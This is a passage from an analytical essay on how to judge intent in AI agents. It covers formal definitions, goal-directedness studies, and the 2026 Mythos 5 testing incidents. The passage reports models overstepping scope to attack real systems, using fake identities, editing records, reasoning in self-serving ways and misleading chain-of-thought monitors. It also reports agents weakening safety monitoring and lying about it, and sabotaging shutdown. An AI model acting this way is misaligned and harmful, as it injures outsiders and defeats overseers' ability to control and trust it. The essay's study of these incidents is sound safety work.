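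On either explanation, the researchers tried to change one outcome but also changed something else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that it readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Telling a model that something has happened therefore doesn't reliably guarantee it.

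The test is also very broad, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, because anything that adapts may count as having intent. Like functional intent, the test arguably covers a thermostat. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their definition but applies it to an algorithm's design, so that an outcome is intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This avoids some awkward questions about the algorithm's beliefs, but it probably reveals more about the designers' intentions than the algorithm's.

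### Ashton's case for counting side effects

Hal Ashton thinks a legal definition of intent should also cover side effects that are almost certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) argues that an algorithm with a single goal and little common sense is more likely to do something criminal as a side effect than as an aim. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money. The definition implied that he intended to collect the money but not to kill the passengers.

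Ashton therefore adds a formal version of oblique intention. Suppose an agent does *a* in order to achieve *Y*. It obliquely intends a side effect *X* if, by its own estimate, at least one of these is true:

*P*(*X* given *a*) > *C*

*P*(*X* given *a* and *Y*) > *C*

Here *P* is probability and *C* is a threshold close to 1. Like Lord Hailsham's wording, the second line covers an unreliable bomb, even one with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. It would also cover the delivery robot if the garden gate were locked half the time, forcing the robot back to the road. The robot would have only a 50% chance of crushing the flowers, but it would be certain to crush them whenever the delivery was fast.

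Neither line of the definition mentions utility, so an investigator needs to know what the agent expected but not how much it valued each result, which is an advantage with AI systems. But the definition is too broad. Ashton notes that under it the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping, and that surgeons would still need a separate defence.

Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is also broad, because it can count an outcome as aimed for if the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. Taken literally, this means the robot directly intended to crush the flowers, because it could have taken the road. The bomber would also directly intend the deaths, so few cases would be left that count only as oblique intention. Ashton defends the rule by saying it reflects how courts treat someone who fires a gun at another person's head. But courts infer intent this way because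 they can't see into the gunman's mind. The availability of a safer option may be good evidence that an agent aimed at an outcome, but it doesn't make that outcome the agent's aim.

### Delight, dislike and indifference

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can depend on very small differences in utility. Suppose the delivery robot values crushing the flowers at 0.01, so crossing the garden is now worth 10.01. Guaranteeing a fast delivery raises the road's value only to 10. The road becomes as good as the garden only if we guarantee the crushed flowers as well, so under the definition the robot intended to crush them, even though it would have crossed the garden for the speed alone. Duff distinguished managers who are delighted by a price rise from managers who act in order to get one, but here both this definition and Ward and colleagues' version treat the two alike. Nobody could estimate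 a language model's utilities precisely enough to rule out such a case.

Disliking harm makes less difference. If crushed flowers are worth −3, going through the garden is worth 7, which is still better than taking the road, and the robot still doesn't intend to crush them. Under this definition, then, neither a reluctant robot nor an indifferent one intends the harm. Likewise, if a child were asleep in the garden and the robot placed no value on the child's safety, it would not intend to injure the child.

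Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with such cases by measuring blame separately:

blame = increase in the probability of harm × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

Crossing the garden raises the probability of crushed flowers from 0 to 1. If we count the slower delivery as an extra cost of 4 and set *N* at 10, the robot's degree of blame is 1 × (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6. Whoever makes the judgement chooses *N*, and a larger *N* gives the cost less weight, so setting it at 100 raises the degree of blame to 0.96. The formula also works with the probabilities an agent *should* have had, so it can cover harms that were foreseeable but not foreseen, such as those caused by a doctor who never read a drug's warnings.

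### Measuring goals in current agents

Some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness, which is roughly how strongly a system's behaviour serves a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. They estimated what each model could achieve if it fully used its abilities, and calculated:

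goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices average 14 cm, and the model could build 18 cm but builds only 17 cm, it scores (17 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 0.75. Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1. Models often took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was only part of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Companies have since released much more capable agents, so the scores are out of date. The formula also measures how hard a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, so a high score would not show whether it was also pursuing another goal.

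Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals that nobody had set. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only those runs might conclude that someone had told the model to collect keys.

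They also trained a separate program to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many mistakes came from false beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal, as when a robot crushes flowers because it took them for grass. But the reconstruction was only about 75% accurate at best, and with four possible moves, some wrong ones would match the map by chance. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its behaviour did not reliably change, so they could not show that the map was guiding it.

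*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also tries to read a model's sub-goals from its internal activity and then intervenes on them. Even a successful intervention may not settle whether the model has intent. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of models on a guessing game and simulated stock trading. Behaviour that looked deceptive sometimes appeared without the mechanism meant to explain it. In other cases, what the recipient knew did affect whether a model preferred to deceive. Shkolnikov argues that even finding such a mechanism does not establish that the model is an agent in the deception.

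A different approach grades a system's general capacity for intention. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that covers purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. For the purpose criterion, a system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and 3 if it keeps to the goal despite distractions. A regulator might use these grades to decide which systems need closer supervision, but a system with high grades can still cause harm by accident.

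Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same path could fit all three. The objection is sound, but an investigator may not need a complete description of the goal. Knowing which route the delivery robot takes when the road is just as fast as crossing a garden may be enough to predict whether it will avoid the next garden.

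Their objection about groups of agents is harder to answer. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) shows how to extend formal definitions of intent to several agents, but an investigator would still have to estimate what each agent valued and believed about the others.

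## What investigators could learn about an AI agent's intent

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in two security tests that went wrong. Both times it was trying to finish a hacking exercise and wrote that its targets were simulated. The tests left a detailed record of what the model did and wrote. Investigators could restart it at any point in that record, change what it saw and question it as often as they liked, which nobody can do with the directors of a fuel company.

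### Two tests that reached strangers

Anthropic disclosed the first incident on 30 July. An outside partner had built an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve secret data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, expecting a user at the fictional company to install it.

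PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One firm's machine leaked login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database.

In the second test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on a hacking challenge for a total of 122 runs, with internet access deliberately left on and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

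In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

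### Which harms were means

The deception was a means of completing the task, although AISI makes it sound like a side effect by writing that it emerged "as a by-product" of pursuing the task. The fake identities served only to persuade the maintainer, and Mythos 5 would not have needed them if he had accepted the code at once. When the first attempt ran into trouble, the model changed its story to keep the plan going, much as Bratman's pilot follows the children to their new school.

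The installations on strangers' machines were a side effect. Mythos 5 published the package to reach one simulated user, and its plan would have worked just as well if nobody else had installed it. But the model entered the security firm's database deliberately, using login details leaked through those installations.

None of this shows that Mythos 5 intended to deceive a *real* person. Someone who lies to a character in a game intends to deceive the character. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it intended to deceive whoever ran the project but was mistaken about who that was. Its aim was fairly clear from the start, so the investigators spent most of their work on finding out what it believed.

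### Four ways to look for a belief

Anthropic used four methods, and each has weaknesses.

The first way to investigate an agent's intent was to read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Models don't write down everything that influences them, and what they write can mislead a reader. Anthropic tried monitors that search the chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the package incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk.

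Investigators also asked follow-up questions by cutting the record off at some point, inserting a question and reading the model's answer. The wording matters a great deal. "What's going on?" often gets a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. The answer may also include an idea that came from the question and played no part in the original run.

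Resampling means re-running an agent from a chosen point in a recorded episode, often after editing what it sees, to learn whether its behaviour changes. The method does not depend on the agent's honesty. But another AI model has to simulate the outside world's responses, and may do so unconvincingly. The record also contains the agent's earlier actions, so the agent may misbehave in a re-run partly because it is continuing a pattern.

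Finally, investigators looked at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. One tool turns these into paragraphs of English, which sometimes contain invented details. Another gives each word a score for how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before it. In the package incident, the two tools gave weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic's release document for the model, *claude fable 5*, had reported a stronger finding from earlier tests, that Mythos 5 was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them, though an agent can know that it is breaking a rule without wanting to hurt anyone.

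Anthropic trusts the first two methods most, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them. But both rely on the model's own account, and the investigators were trying to find out whether that account was honest. AI models also sorted most of the answers, and Anthropic could not check all of the sorting by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err the same way in both conditions.

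### The same evidence, in and out of context

Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions during the package incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model and asked whether each result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of a real system in its chain of thought. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

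The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original was working on a task and had no particular reason to comment. The original had also been told in its instructions that it was offline, and an honest agent would give that some weight.

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much weight the evidence carries. Suppose the instructions leave an agent 99% sure that everything around it is simulated, and that each realistic result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation.

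| Realistic results seen | Probability that the internet is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 4% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 39% |
| Four | 72% |

An agent could reasonably dismiss the first result, but not hundreds of them, unless one explanation covered them all. An extremely good replica of the internet would be such an explanation, because then the results would not be independent. Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned this way. But a careful agent with that theory would look for ways to test it, and Mythos 5 never tested it systematically after reaching the real internet.

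The agent's answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it settled on the plan to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems when the investigators asked. That figure fell to about 15% some 180 actions later and was close to zero when the agent published the package, even though it had kept encountering signs that the internet was real.

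An agent's apparent change of mind may partly reflect what a summary left out. A long job produces more text than a model can process at once, so the system periodically replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Acknowledgement of real effects fell almost to zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second.

### Stronger evidence, same behaviour

If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it more hesitant. To test this, the investigators added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificates, to the preceding output and resampled from the point where it was about to commit to the package. It wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the proportion in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about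 45%.

The model's willingness to act depended little on the probability it gave that it was in a simulation. When it acknowledged that real harm was possible and investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered that to 1 or 2% when pressed, although it had received no new information.

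A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica had a much larger effect. When the investigators added this line, attempts to upload the package by the original route fell to 0%. In 22% of these runs, the model looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This is probably the best evidence about its aims from either incident, because a model would have reason to do this if it only wanted to finish the exercise, but not if it wanted to harm strangers.

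The investigators also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A language model may behave this way simply because it is continuing the pattern of its own recent text, whereas we would suspect a person of forgetfulness or bad faith.

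### The claim Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic said in its first report, on 30 July, that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The press repeated this explanation, with Axios reporting in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

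The claim rested on the chain of thought, in which the model regularly called the internet simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. By then, it had the results from isolated outputs and from resampling, which were hard to reconcile with a sincere and settled belief.

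Anthropic did not claim the opposite either. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning, and the model's answers contradicted each other too often to tell which, if any, were sincere.

The correction made Anthropic's product look worse while the company was preparing to sell shares, which is some reason to believe it. But Anthropic had agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the same records, and METR might soon have exposed an overly generous account.

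### What the October investigations added

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation of the AISI incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the attack on the open-source project in depth and, separately, the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. It judged the model harshly. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarizes the conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

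Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They started from a compaction summary of the record just before the model submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. Some copies of the model then continued the task for up to 50 turns with simulated responses, while others answered direct questions about the maintainer.

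After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results look worse than Anthropic's 0%, but the two experiments concern different incidents, and AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Anthropic also gave the model its statement directly, while AISI's clarifications were inside a long summary. The scope reminders had already shown that information affects Mythos 5 much more when it is recent.

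It is also hard to call the model inconsistent, because one copy said that the attack would harm a real person and another copy carried it out. A person who did both would be a hypocrite, but the copy that attacked may never have considered whether anyone would be harmed. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The gap between what the copies said and what they did also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but was slight or absent in the other models they compared.

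Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file is almost no evidence of that. In another, circular argument, the model reasoned that no responsible designer would make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the person it was attacking could not be a stranger.

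All 15 bad arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue, which the researchers take as evidence of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer really was a person. Good arguments are easier to find for a true conclusion, so we would expect most bad arguments to favour the false one. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

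AISI then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it wrote down when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
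| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it thought the attack would not work. A more capable model with the same dispositions might have attempted it.

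### Why did newer models do better?

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never completed the attack in AISI's scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two investigations differ on whether this is because Anthropic trained the newer models better or because the models more often recognized the scenarios as tests.

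Anthropic had already suggested in September that changes to its training were responsible. It had found that adding training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. AISI's researchers are not confident that the newer models are better aligned. In their scenarios, the newer Anthropic models wrote about the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

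Anthropic's training experiment is better evidence than a simple comparison of old and new models, because it varied the training itself. But its result is also a test score, and the extra training might have taught the model to recognize tests. The score could partly reflect that and partly reflect a real change in the model.

The newer models looked worse in Anthropic's own replication of the package incident than in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In each of those runs, the two newer models first stated that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to say what they would have done in a real one. To choose between the explanations, researchers would need tasks that the newer models cannot tell apart from ordinary work.

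### Intent, knowledge, recklessness or self-serving reasoning

The evidence bears differently on four things that an accuser might say about Mythos 5.

| Claim | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It aimed to harm real people | It kept attacking after clarifications that the maintainer was real | It had no use for the harm, and looked for a simulated alternative when told plainly |
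| It knew they were real | When asked, copies with enough clarifications usually said so | The original runs had no such clarifications, and its answers were inconsistent |
| It knowingly ran a risk of harming them | Most answers acknowledged possible real effects soon after it chose its plan | The answers came from copies that investigators had prompted |
| It reasoned in a self-serving way | It read the same evidence differently when it had a task to finish | Its instructions gave it some reason to expect a simulation |

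The first claim is the weakest. Mythos 5 intended to deceive the maintainer and to break into systems, but the investigations give no reason to think it wanted anyone to suffer. The second claim is plausible at some moments but unproven for either incident as a whole. Opus 4.7, another model in Anthropic's investigation, is a clearer case of knowledge. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed, because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

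The evidence for recklessness is stronger, at least in the package incident. Anthropic uses the word to mean a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. The *Model Penal Code* is stricter because it requires the agent to be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger is small, but finishing an exercise hardly justifies it. It is unclear whether the agent was aware of the risk during the original run or became aware of it only when someone asked.

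Self-serving reasoning does not fit neatly into any of the code's four levels of fault. The closest legal idea is wilful blindness, but the code's version excuses anyone who actually believes that the suspected fact is false. Mythos 5 repeatedly said that it believed in the simulation, but neither investigation could establish whether it actually did.

Self-serving reasoning doesn't require a hidden motive either. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. For example, a model in training might sometimes decide that an obstacle is fake and carry on, and in other attempts treat the obstacle as real and fail. If only finished tasks earn a reward, training will strengthen the first habit. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went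 on, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. AISI's researchers also describe their evidence for the explanation as indirect.

OpenAI described a similar puzzle on 20 October, when it said it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

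### The sceptics' case

Christopher Summerfield and his co-authors at AISI argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that people are far too quick to credit AI models with schemes and motives. They compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had grown close to their animals saw conversation in gestures that had simpler explanations. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

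Summerfield and his colleagues saw the same faults in much of the work on scheming. It relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions or a clear theory of what scheming was, and described models in words meant for describing human minds. They argued that researchers needed better evidence before announcing scheming, not that scheming was impossible.

Parts of this criticism apply to the Mythos 5 investigations. They include a striking anecdote, the attack on the maintainer, and use terms for human failings, such as "dishonesty" and "motivated reasoning". But they also include the kind of controlled experiments the sceptics wanted. One compared the model's behaviour under real evidence, fake evidence and no added evidence, and another repeated a test across 100 scenarios and eight models. The investigators also mostly describe an agent that pursued its assigned task too hard,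 and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task in its own incidents.

A second sceptical result comes from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Another group had found that models working through maths problems sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like a wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda noticed that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared in all three models they tested.

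Ambiguity probably contributed to both Mythos 5 incidents. Anthropic did not specify which systems were in scope for its exercise. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Ambiguity also cannot explain why a clear reminder became much less effective within three turns, or why Mythos 5 sometimes continued under a heading with an instruction not to attack.

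Even if the sceptics are right about the agent's motive, the maintainer would have been no safer. An agent that deceives people because nobody told it not to can do as much damage as one with goals of its own, although clearer instructions are more likely to stop the first kind.

### When the agent suspects a test

A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it otherwise would because it thinks nobody real is involved, while a model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real programmer.

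A model that thinks someone is checking it may behave better. Suppose a well-behaved model would refuse to attack in 99% of tests it recognized, and a model that behaves well only when watched would refuse in 95%. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 in favour of the well-behaved model. Even a hundred refusals would add little if they all resulted from the same ability to spot tests.

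Reading the chain of thought will not reliably reveal whether an agent suspects that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 hardly ever wrote about an alignment test while it worked, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question. The newer Anthropic models write such suspicions down more often, but investigators may not be able to rely on that. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

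Excusing bad behaviour whenever a model writes that its surroundings are simulated would be a mistake. Mythos 5 wrote this in both incidents and was wrong. OpenAI has detected simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model has written that nothing is real. That seems right for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it doesn't establish what the model was trying to do.

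### The developer and the tester

Mythos 5's intentions are not evidence of what Anthropic or AISI wanted. It deceived a maintainer as a means to an end, but the deception was of no use to either organization, and the publicity was bad for both.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. AISI says it did not anticipate that agents would use this access against real people. It perhaps could have anticipated this, because Anthropic had said in its release document in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that it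 had run the agents with no network sandboxing. If this was a fault, it looks more like negligence than recklessness, though AISI points out that such settings were common among evaluators.

In the package incident, Anthropic's partner had meant to keep the model offline, so even the internet access was an accident. Anthropic knew that its models could be reckless, but it had not seen anything this severe in its checks before release. If rewarding Mythos 5 for finishing tasks did teach it to reason in a self-serving way, that was an unwelcome side effect for a company that sells its models as trustworthy.

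Both organizations changed their practices afterwards. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with monitoring during runs and tighter limits on internet access. An organization could make such changes because it regretted the harm or mainly because it feared embarrassment. Whether each took reasonable care before July matters more to anyone who judges conduct alone. METR may be able to find out in Anthropic's case, because its agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.
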